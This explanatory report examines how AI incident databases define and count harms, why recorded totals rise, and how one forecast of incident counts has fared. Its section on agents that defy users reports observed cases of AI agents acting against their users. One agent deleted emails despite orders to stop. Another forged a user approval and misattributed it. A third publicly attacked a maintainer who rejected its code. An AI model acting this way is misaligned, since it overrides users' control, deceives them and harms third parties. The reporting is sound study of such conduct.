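# Will AI incidents keep becoming more frequent without governance intervention?

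## What counts as an AI incident, and who does the counting?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system leads to harm. Examples include a driverless car hitting a cyclist and a phone scammer using a cloned voice to steal a pensioner's savings. Few laws require anyone to report such events, so most of what researchers know about them comes from public databases that collect news stories. The yearly totals in those databases have risen since 2022. The rise may mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, as people often argue, but the totals also depend on what each database accepts as an incident and on how much people use AI.

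Researchers rely mainly on two databases. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), whose human editors work from reports that anyone can submit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), a program that extracts events from world news every day.

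*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AIID and explained that aviation was one of the database's models. In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an "incident" is a close call, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew puts out at once. The AI field uses "incident" more loosely, usually for cases where harm happened, and the two databases differ on whether to count close calls.

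### Incidents, hazards and near harm

The OECD's definitions come from Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*. For them an event is an AI incident if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
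- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

This definition is broad. Financial loss counts as harm to property, and training a model on copyrighted material can count as an incident before anyone has used the model. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards.

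The AIID uses a different definition. Its current rulebook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The harm need only be alleged because the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. A near harm is one that events were on course to cause until something outside the system stopped them. A robot that starts moving dangerously therefore counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The editors classify dangers that involve no alleged harm or near harm separately as "issues", which roughly match the OECD's hazards.

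Incident 8, an early entry in the AIID, concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) cites it as a typical near harm, because the behaviour would have hurt someone had the surroundings been different. The AIID therefore counts it as an incident. Under the OECD's definition it is a hazard, so it would be excluded from a total of incidents but included in the combined total of incidents and hazards, which AIM displays at the top of its list.

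The OECD's definition does not always give the smaller count. In September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed a demonstration in which researchers used AI tools to exploit a flaw in Georgia's voting equipment and match voters to their ballots. AIM labelled it an incident on the grounds that a demonstrated vulnerability is already a realised harm. Atherton and McGregor's guide normally treats a proof of concept with no real-world exploitation as an issue rather than an incident. AIM's hazards that week also included a television interview with Anthropic's chief executive and an appeal by the UN human rights chief, neither of which would pass the AIID's test of a specific event. As of July 2025 the field had no agreed definition, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

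### One court filing, two databases

On 9 April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. The motion contained fabricated and misquoted legal authorities, some of them AI "hallucinations", meaning plausible text that a model made up. Opposing lawyers noticed the errors, and on 18 April a partner at the firm wrote to the judge to apologise (Wilbur, 2026, *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*). Reuters carried the story on 21 April.

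A story like this enters the AIID only if someone submits it, by filling in a form with the article's address, author, date and full text. An editor then asks whether there is a specific event, whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and whether anyone suffered more than ordinary inconvenience. Atherton and McGregor count an invented legal citation as an incident once it reaches a court or another setting where it has consequences, but not if a lawyer catches it in a private draft. The editor also checks whether the database already covers the event. If it does, the editor adds the article to the existing record as another report. If not, the editor opens a new incident number and writes a title and a short description.

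This case became *Incident 1558* in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The record carries the date of the filing, 9 April, and groups three reports, from Reuters, the New York Times and the Guardian. It lists the court and the parties to the case among those harmed. It names no maker of the AI tool because the guide forbids editors to guess. If a judge later imposed a sanction, the coverage would be added to the same incident. The system depends on few people. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that seven submitters, counting "Anonymous" as one, accounted for more than 70% of the 657 incidents in the AIID in May 2024.

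OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how AIM finds incidents in the news without anyone having to submit them. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 news articles a day and clusters those about the same event. AIM takes the clusters with AI-related tags. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately and change the cluster's label if most of its articles point to a different one. Another model writes the title and summary from three leading articles and compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already in AIM to decide whether to merge them.

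This process also produced the OECD's entry for the court filing, *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing* (2026). The entry has a machine-written summary and is dated 21 April, the day the apology made the news. The AIID dates the incident twelve days earlier. Both dates fall in the same year, but an error filed in late December could be counted in different years by the two databases.

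A larger difference is how the two databases handle later news about the same event. AIM attaches new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. A sanction or lawsuit months later can therefore create a second AIM entry, whereas the AIID would add a report to the existing one. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues ran into this in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), when they searched AIM for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching US entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

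Automation also makes AIM far bigger than the AIID. AIM's total rose from about 17,630 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 to about 19,660 in early December, or about 25 a day. It added more entries in those twelve weeks than the AIID had numbered in its whole history up to the Sullivan & Cromwell filing. Some of the gain may come from older events, because the OECD has been relabelling its archive with the method it adopted in November 2024. The AIM and AIID totals are not estimates of the same quantity.

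Two other projects come up often in this literature. The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has a wider scope that includes controversies. For example, it has an entry on scientific journals that published papers with AI-written introductions, which Agarwal and Nene think does not meet the OECD's definition of an incident. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID. It uses a language model to sort them by type of risk and to score the severity of each in ten categories of harm, as described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). Spot checks suggested that the model's severity score differed from a human's by one or two points for roughly a fifth of incidents.

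### Three factors behind every count

Mengesha and colleagues observe that a raw count of incidents mixes at least three things: how much people use AI, how often a use does harm, and how likely a harm is to be noticed and reported. Written as a formula:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × reporting probability**

Exposure is the amount of AI use in which a given harm could occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per use is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. Aviation measures its safety this way, and McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. Reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event ends up in a given database. Multiplying exposure by harm per use gives the actual number of harms, which nobody observes directly.

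Suppose people hold a billion conversations with chatbots in one year and three billion in the next. Meanwhile the chatbots improve, and journalists take more interest in their failures.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (conversations) | 1 billion | 3 billion | × 3 |
| Harm per use | 1 per million | 0.6 per million | × 0.6 |
| Actual harms | 1,000 | 1,800 | × 1.8 |
| Reporting probability | 2% | 3% | × 1.5 |
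| Recorded incidents | 20 | 54 | × 2.7 |

The number of incidents in the database has nearly tripled, even though each conversation has become 40% safer, because use has tripled and reporting has risen by half. These factors multiply, so harm per use would have to fall by 78% to keep the recorded count level.

These numbers are invented, but Mengesha and colleagues estimate that something similar happened with real chatbots. They estimate that US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million of those conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds while their share fell from 60% to about 33%. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two to twelve. The estimate is rough because it applies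 OpenAI's published figures to every company's chatbots. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell.

Reporting probability is the easiest of the three to overlook, and court filings give a sense of its size. *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* (Mukunda, 2026) mentions a specialist database of AI errors in court filings that grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. The AIID held somewhat more than 750 incidents in 2024 and had reached number 1558 by the Sullivan & Cromwell filing. It had therefore added about 800 records for all kinds of AI harm, too few to include all those filings. The AIID records an error by a famous firm but often misses one by a litigant without a lawyer.

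The formula's unit has to stay the same throughout, and for AI harms it often does not. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as one per family. If they group many harms into one incident, the recorded count falls just as it would if fewer harms had come to light. The factors also differ between kinds of harm, so a database's total is a sum of many such products, and it can rise because a single kind, such as deepfake scams, has surged. Exposure to deliberate misuse is hard to measure because attackers do not report how often they try. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers against presenting AIID counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

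### What the question asks

"Will AI incidents keep becoming more frequent?" can therefore be a question about recorded incidents, actual harms or harm per use. The databases, and forecasts based on them, cover recorded incidents. The public presumably cares most about actual harms, while an engineer or an insurer would want to know a product's harm per use. In the invented example above, recorded incidents rose 170%, actual harms rose 80% and harm per use fell 40% over the same two years.

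Nobody can observe a world "without governance intervention", which here means a law, an act of a regulator or another binding rule meant to reduce AI harm or have it reported. Voluntary steps by companies don't count. Some binding rules already exist. Mengesha and colleagues list reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act and in a California law on the most advanced models, both of which they consider narrow, and a New York law follows in 2027. The recent record therefore comes from a lightly governed world, and extending its trend does not show what would happen with no rules at all. It is easier to answer what would happen if governments left the present rules roughly as they are, compared with what would happen if they did more. That comparison also needs to distinguish the frequency of recorded incidents from the frequency of harm, since a law that only requires companies to report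 would increase the first without increasing the second.

Incident counts also don't measure severity. The AIID counts a fatal crash as one incident and a court filing that the lawyers later corrected as another, and its editors deliberately keep the threshold low enough to include both. Perset and Aranda, by contrast, distinguish grades of harm. A "serious" incident involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and an AI "disaster" disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. If the number of incidents halved in a year but one of them was a disaster, the yearly totals would still show an improvement.

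## How much have recorded incidents grown?

Every major count of AI incidents has risen in recent years, but by very different amounts. The AIID's yearly total grew by a little over half between 2024 and 2025, while a newer count of AI systems that defied or deceived their users grew fivefold in five months. But incidents have fallen as a share of all news about AI.

### The AI Incident Database

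The most often quoted yearly AIID totals come from the AI Index, an annual data report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives totals of under 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The 2025 total is 55% higher than the 2024 total and more than three and a half times that of any year before 2022.

The series begins in 2012, eight years before the AI Incident Database (AIID) launched, because it sorts incidents by when they happened rather than when editors added them. Totals for past years therefore keep changing. In September 2026, for example, editors added a case that a local television station had reported in October 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant tracked his estranged wife with a licence-plate reader system. The same week they added an October 2024 knife attack on three small boys in Zurich.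 The attacker was about to stand trial, and according to the indictment, he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack.

Such late additions are common. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026, numbered 1471 to 1618. Of the first 122 (numbers 1471 to 1592), 72 are dated 2026, 37 are dated 2025, ten are dated between 2020 and 2024, and three have no date. The 37 incidents from 2025 alone would raise that year's total from 362 to about 400.

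A published total is therefore a snapshot of the database on a particular date. Stanford HAI warns that its figures may not match the AIID's own, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), a widely used chart of the same series, carries a similar warning. Totals of 215 for 2024 and 346 for 2025 also circulate, probably from snapshots taken on other dates. None of these figures is wrong, but a year-to-year growth rate calculated across different snapshots can mislead.

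There is no full-year total for 2026 yet. The AIID added about 49 incidents a month from May to July, and its numbering had reached 1697 by 19 September, which is about the same pace. If the whole batch resembles the 122 incidents above, only about 30 of the 49 monthly additions concerned events from 2026. So far, that is roughly the same as the 2025 average of 30 a month, based on that year's total of 362, but editors will keep adding 2026 events for years.

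### The OECD's monitor

Stanford HAI reports that monthly incidents in AIM, excluding hazards, peaked at 435 in January 2026 and averaged 326 over the preceding six months. January was a third above that average, so measuring growth up to that month overstates the underlying trend.

For the rest of 2026, the best guide is AIM's running total of incidents and hazards, which stood at about 18,710 on 31 October. The total grew by about 23 entries a day (roughly 700 a month) between mid-September and the end of October, and by about 28 a day (roughly 850 a month) between then and early December.

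Most of the apparent doubling in those monthly figures since January comes from hazards, such as Poland's purchase of military drones, which the OECD listed in late October. Of 33 entries from the top of the list on 14 September and 31 October, 19 were incidents. If that share holds generally, AIM was adding about 400 incidents a month in early autumn and closer to 500 in November, which is around the January peak or somewhat above it. The sample is small, so these estimates could easily be off by 100 in either direction, even before allowing for relabelled older events.

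### Which kinds of incident have grown

The MIT AI Incident Tracker shows that the mix of incidents in the AIID has changed as the total has grown. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which publishes the tracker, reports that the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share that people caused on purpose. The share in which an AI system wasn't capable or robust enough fell. Systems for generating images, voices and video now account for around half of all reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022.

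These categories overlap. For example, a fake video of a politician promoting an investment scheme counts as fraud, as intentional harm and as the product of a video generator. An earlier version of the summary for the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* also listed false or misleading information among the rising categories, but the current version does not.

A rough calculation suggests that generated images, voices and video account for most of the increase. About 180 of the 362 incidents in 2025, or half, involved generated media. Before 2022, there were fewer than 100 incidents of all kinds each year. If there were 100, and a fifth of them involved generated media, then incidents of this kind have grown by about 160, which is roughly 60% of the total increase of about 260. The true share is probably higher, since convincing image and voice generators were not widely available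 before 2022.

The number of capability failures can rise even as their share of incidents falls. If they had made up 20% of incidents in 2024 and 15% in 2025 (invented figures), their number would still have risen from 47 to 54. The tracker shows that these failures have grown more slowly than deliberate misuse, but not whether AI systems fail less often than they used to.

The tracker's labels are also uncertain. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two human reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. On the broad type of risk, most of the models agreed with the reviewers' joint verdict about as often as the reviewers had agreed with each other. The models did badly at assigning the EU AI Act's risk levels, and four of the eight did worse than chance. That casts doubt on the tracker's finding that the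 share of incidents in the Act's "unacceptable" category has risen every year since 2022 to reach 4%. With only ten incidents, changing one label moves a score by ten percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about small trends in any category.

The incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 show a similar mix. Atherton sorts them by theme as follows:

| Theme | New incidents |
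|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence operations | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy, news and other formal records | 19 |
| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and other synthetic media | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or delusions | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
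| Policing, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 |
| Employment, pricing and profiling | 5 |

About half of the incidents (76 of 148) fall under the four themes that consist mostly of fabricated media: scams, influence operations, sexual images and other synthetic media. However, 14 of the 25 political incidents come from Kosovo, where Atherton searched back through local coverage for cases that the international press had missed. He warns against using the themes to measure how often each harm occurs.

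### AI agents that defy their users

AI agents are systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by editing files or sending emails. Incidents in which an agent does something its user has forbidden are becoming more common, but neither news-based database is well suited to recording them because they are rarely newsworthy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looks for such cases on the social network X through its Loss of Control Observatory, which has run since February 2026 with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

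Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, explain how the count works. They are interested in "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. Because clear cases are rare, they count "scheming-related" incidents, in which an AI system either acts against its user's or developer's wishes or conceals something, without necessarily doing both. They found these incidents in four steps:

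1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included either an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model threw out posts that were clearly irrelevant and kept the doubtful ones. This left 183,420 posts, a figure that is easily mistaken for the number that went into the screening.
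3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read each remaining post, including any screenshots, and scored the evidence out of 9. It gave 895 posts a score of 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event and removed cases that came from experiments. This left 698 incidents.

In one of these incidents, an agent with access to a user's inbox deleted or archived hundreds of emails while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Claude wrote itself a message approving the launch of a website, launched the site, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. In the highest-scoring incident, the only one to receive an 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, though some users permanently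 lost data.

The number of credible incidents rose from 65 in the first 32 days of the study to 319 in the last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether this was because people on X were talking more about AI misbehaving. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that mentioned AI alongside any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. Credible incidents therefore grew from 0.21% to 0.61% of the posts that passed the screening.

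This comparison makes it unlikely that the rise came from more chatter alone. The researchers note that people may also have been using more agents, the agents may have become more prone to misbehave, or users may have become better at documenting what went wrong. The total also depends on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the score for evidence that is clear but partial, minor in scope or somewhat doubtful. With a threshold of 6, the study would have found 182. The scoring was fairly reliable in a test on 52 posts, where Opus 4.6 agreed with the consensus of two human reviewers slightly more closely than the reviewers had agreed with each other. Some screenshots may still be fake, because the researchers filtered for plausibility but did not contact most of the people who had posted them.

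The observatory has since published further figures. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update of 28 August, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) and other outlets presented this near doubling as a record. That seems to conflict with the 319 incidents in the last month of the original study, but the periods differ in length, and the record belongs to a later period than July. Daily averages make this clearer:

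| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

According to Sina, the previous peak was 10.5 incidents a day, in March. July fell slightly short of that, and the 30 days to 7 August exceeded it by about 8%. The fivefold rise therefore happened between October and March. The rate then fell by roughly half before recovering in July, so the doubling between June and July is mostly a return to the March level. AI use grew for another five months after March, but the new high was only slightly above the old one. The incidents may have become more serious over that time, since the researchers told the press that a growing proportion involved severe deception.

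Sina reports that the observatory had recorded 1,664 cases by 9 August. News reports attribute all of these to 2026, but the total may include the cases from late 2025. Eastern Eye (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases, so the data mainly cover coding agents and the people who use them for work.

The three projects record these events very differently. The observatory counted 464 incidents in June and July, while the AIID added 11 under agents and cybersecurity from May to July. In one of the 11, from February, an agent tried to delete a Meta safety researcher's emails despite her commands to stop. This is apparently the inbox case described above. AIM picked up the observatory's findings through press coverage. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers all of the roughly 300 July incidents as a single entry.

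### Two measures that have not risen

The OECD says at the top of AIM's list that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The chart beside it shows incidents as a percentage of all AI events that AIM finds in the press. This share can fall while the number of incidents rises. If AIM found 200 incidents among 4,000 AI events in one month, and 400 among 10,000 in a month a few years later, the share would drop from 5% to 4% even though incidents had doubled.

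Incidents make up a falling share of AI news because other AI news has grown even faster. The share would have risen if journalists had simply shifted from reporting on AI products to reporting on AI harms. The fall fits the idea that AIM's rising count partly reflects a general boom in AI coverage.

However, the share is weak evidence about safety. The denominator includes stories about product launches, investment deals, stock prices and political speeches, none of which measures how much people use AI. More stories about data centres would lower the share without making any AI system safer, and if investors lost interest in AI and business coverage fell, the share would rise even if harm had not increased.

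The choice of denominator can change the direction of the trend. In the observatory's data, incidents tripled as a share of the posts that passed the first screening. Those posts already concerned AI systems behaving badly, so the ratio measures how often a complaint came with good evidence. AIM's ratio measures the share of newspaper coverage of AI that concerns harms.

A second measure, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident, was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, according to a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. The survey doesn't depend on press coverage, but it does depend on managers noticing incidents and admitting to them, and it had no respondents in China. The organisations that did report incidents reported more of them in 2025. Among this group, the share with three to five incidents in the year rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or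 two fell from 42% to 29%.

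## What do existing forecasts predict, and how have they done?

*AI Incident Forecasting*, a report completed in November 2025, uses a statistical model to extend the AIID's yearly totals to 2030. The model predicts about 1,900 recorded incidents that year, roughly five times the 362 recorded in 2025. A follow-up blog post in January 2026 said that yearly incidents could grow 6- to 11-fold within five years. The project took first place among more than 35 entries in a hackathon hosted by two AI safety organisations, Apart Research and BlueDot Impact. Most other forecasts of AI harm come from expert surveys and forecasting sites, and they usually estimate the odds of a single large disaster rather than a yearly count.

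### How the model works

The model handles the total number of incidents and the mix of types separately. For the total, it uses Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. The method assumes that each year has an expected number of incidents and that the actual number scatters around it by chance. The expected number follows a trend, which the team allowed to change in 2021, when recorded incidents began to climb faster. In its basic form:

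**log(expected incidents in year t) = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − 2021)**

Here a sets the level and b the growth up to 2021. The last term is zero until 2021 and then counts the years since, so c is the extra growth after the change. Because the left side is a logarithm, the expected count is multiplied by the same factor each year, e^b before the change and e^(b+c) after it. If b and c add up to 0.37, for instance, the expected count rises by about 45% a year, and the formula has no term that would slow this growth.

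The full model also lets the curve bend slightly at a few other points, with a penalty on large coefficients so that one odd year can't swing it too far. Recent years count for more than older ones. The data for 2025 stopped partway through the year, so the team estimated the full-year total by dividing the count so far by the share of a year's incidents that normally falls before the same month. In an invented example, 150 incidents so far and a share of 60% would give an estimate of 250. A final step, called isotonic regression, removes declines by levelling them out. It would turn a projection of 300, 290 and 320 into 295, 295 and 320.

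The team split the total by type using multinomial logistic regression, which assigns each of seven risk domains a probability so that the seven sum to 100%. They gave extra weight to domains whose share had recently risen sharply.

These totals vary more than chance alone would explain. With an expected value of 302, a Poisson count falls between about 274 and 331 nine times out of ten, but recorded incidents have grown by around half in a single year. The team therefore used Monte Carlo simulations to generate many possible futures, each with slightly different growth and more random scatter than a Poisson distribution allows. The prediction interval is the range containing the middle 90% of those futures.

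### What the model predicts

The median forecast is 302 incidents for 2025, 438 for 2026 and 1,902 for 2030, with a 90% prediction interval for 2030 of about 1,250 to 2,500. The median grows about 45% a year and doubles in a little under two years.

The headline "6 to 11 times" comes from dividing the ends of that interval by 215. The report describes 215 as the 2025 total after the part-year correction, but its table lists 215 as the 2024 total and 302 as the 2025 median. Dividing by 302 instead gives about 4 to 8 times, and dividing by the 362 incidents that Stanford HAI later reported for 2025 gives about 3.5 to 7 times. Even growth of 3.5 times would be fast, but the headline overstates the forecast increase.

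The forecasts by type are as follows:

| Risk domain | Recorded 2024 | Forecast 2025 | Forecast 2030 | Growth 2025–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 83 | 76 | 691 | × 9.1 |
| Misinformation | 40 | 64 | 419 | × 6.5 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 40 | 42 | 206 | × 4.9 |
| Human–computer interaction | 10 | 30 | 190 | × 6.3 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 26 | 37 | 181 | × 4.9 |
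| Privacy and security | 12 | 30 | 123 | × 4.1 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4 | 20 | 82 | × 4.1 |

The team's blog post says that misuse, misinformation and system safety failures will grow fastest, and recommends that policy focus on them. These three have the largest increases in absolute numbers, but in percentage terms safety failures grow more slowly than both the total and problems of human–computer interaction, such as overreliance on chatbots.

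The 2025 column also looks wrong in places. It shows misuse falling from 83 incidents to 76, which is very unlikely because the MIT AI Incident Tracker shows fraud and intentional harm making up a growing share of a growing total. The split by type therefore deserves less trust than the overall forecast.

### The backtest

The team checked the model by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time using only data from earlier years. All three forecasts were too low:

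| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | −7% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | −19% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | −5% |

The model's average error was about 11%, compared with 14% for a naive method that scaled up the average of the previous three years by recent growth. The naive method was closer in 2022 and 2023, but the model had the lower average error because the naive forecast for 2024 was only 160.

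A three-year average is easy to beat because it lags behind any series that is rising quickly. A simpler rule, that next year's percentage growth will equal this year's, would have given 227 for 2024, an error of about 5% in the other direction. For 2025 the same rule gives 310, close to the model's 302. Assuming that recent growth continues therefore reproduces most of the forecast for the total.

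The backtest also provides little evidence about growth after 2021, which matters most for 2030. When the team forecast 2022, the training data stopped at 2021, so the team had no later year from which to estimate the extra growth c. It had one such year for the 2023 forecast and two for the 2024 forecast. The team also chose 2021 as the turning point after seeing the rise that followed, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have done.

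A more serious problem is that the team adjusted the width of the prediction intervals until they covered the backtest results. A narrower setting missed 2023, so the team picked one that covered all three years and described the result as well calibrated and slightly conservative. Because the team used the same three years to set the width and to test it, the backtest provides no independent check on the intervals. Three years would be too few anyway, because intervals that cover only 70% of outcomes in the long run would still cover all three about a third of the time.

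The 2030 interval may also be too narrow. In the backtest, the one-year-ahead intervals had an average "relative width" of 1.68. If that means the width divided by the forecast, as it usually does, the 2030 interval has a relative width of only about 0.66. Uncertainty should be greater for forecasts further ahead, because small errors in the growth rate compound. Starting from 302 incidents, growth of 40% a year leads to about 1,620 in 2030, and growth of 50% to about 2,290. The published interval corresponds to average growth of between 33% and 53% a year. If growth slowed to 20%, there would be about 750 incidents in 2030, far below the interval.

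### How 2025 and 2026 compare with the forecast

Stanford HAI's count of 362 incidents for 2025 is 20% above the median forecast of 302. Part of the gap comes from a difference in the underlying data. The forecasters counted 215 incidents for 2024, while Stanford HAI counted 233, perhaps because the forecasters used only incidents they could match to MIT's labels. Scaling the forecast up by the same proportion gives about 327, which is 10% too low. However, late additions have since brought the 2025 total to about 400, which makes the original forecast roughly 25% too low.

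The forecasts have now been too low four times in a row, whichever comparison is used. The 2025 miss is more serious than it looks because much of the year was over when the team made the forecast. The likely cause is reporting lag. The team corrected for the months remaining in the year, but not for incidents that had happened and were not yet in the database. The team acknowledged this and proposed estimating the lag from the AIID's weekly snapshots.

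The median forecast for 2026 is 438 incidents. At the mid-year pace of roughly 30 a month, the AIID would list around 350 incidents from 2026 by the end of December. Late additions would have to raise that total by a quarter to reach 438, which is plausible given how much the 2025 total has already grown.

If the 2026 total ends up near 438, the forecast will have been close to the actual total but will have overestimated growth from 2025. The 2025 total was well above the forecast, so 438 would be only about 10% higher than a 2025 total of 400, whereas the model predicts 45% annual growth. Growth would then have to speed up again for the annual total to reach 1,902 in 2030. It is too early to say whether growth has slowed, because the 2026 total is far from final.

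AIM's figures are no help in checking the forecast, because its count for January 2026 alone is almost as high as the model's prediction for the AIID for all of 2026.

### What the model assumes

The team was open about most of the model's assumptions. They don't all push the forecast in the same direction:

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Reporting and definitions stay stable | The count could end up higher or lower |
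| Governments introduce no new policy | The count ends up lower if rules reduce harm, but higher if they mainly bring more reports |
| AI adoption never levels off | The count ends up lower, especially in later years |
| Incidents never decline from one year to the next | The count ends up lower |

The forecast could be too high even if its first assumption, that reporting stays stable, holds. If journalists and editors became more likely to record an incident during the years that the model used, that change is part of the 45% growth, and the forecast extends it to 2030. According to the team, one person compiled half of the AIID's reports, so the count could also drop if that person stopped.

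The definition of an incident is also unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) still lists as an unsolved problem whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. The answer will matter more as millions of people come to use the same few models.

The team expected the EU's AI Act to increase recorded incidents at first, by improving detection and reporting, and to reduce severe failures and misuse later. The model includes neither effect, so its forecast comes closest to describing a world where governments continue to do little.

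Saturation matters more in longer-term forecasts. AI use can't keep multiplying once most people and companies use it, and the team noted that incidents would then probably level off, but the formula doesn't account for this. If growth continued at 45% after 2030, the AIID would record about 12,000 incidents in 2035.

The last assumption matters most for predicting whether incidents will keep rising. The model levels out any decline in the yearly totals, and the number of incidents of each type can't fall in the simulations. Every simulated future therefore stays flat or rises, whatever the data look like. The team presented the lower end of the interval as evidence that even its lowest prediction shows a major increase, but its assumptions had already ruled out a decrease. The model therefore can't be used to predict whether incidents will keep rising, only how fast they might rise if they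 do.

### What experts and forecasting sites predict

Expert forecasts don't have this built-in constraint, but they mostly concern much larger harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. In May and June 2026, respondents estimated how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

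Experts and superforecasters also gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it ever happened, would happen by 2031, and a 50% chance that it would happen by 2035. Combined with the experts' 62% chance that it ever happens, this implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

These figures can't be converted into a yearly number of incidents because most AIID entries involve scams, fake videos, false information and other harms far below the survey's threshold. The database could record 1,900 incidents in 2030 even if none of them met that threshold.

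The survey's main question also doesn't specify what governments will do. The same panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The 62% therefore reflects whatever effect the experts expect regulation to have, and their estimate without intervention could well be higher.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to forecasting a world without governance intervention. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts about 24 types of AI risk in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no AI-specific measures. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several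 rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers.

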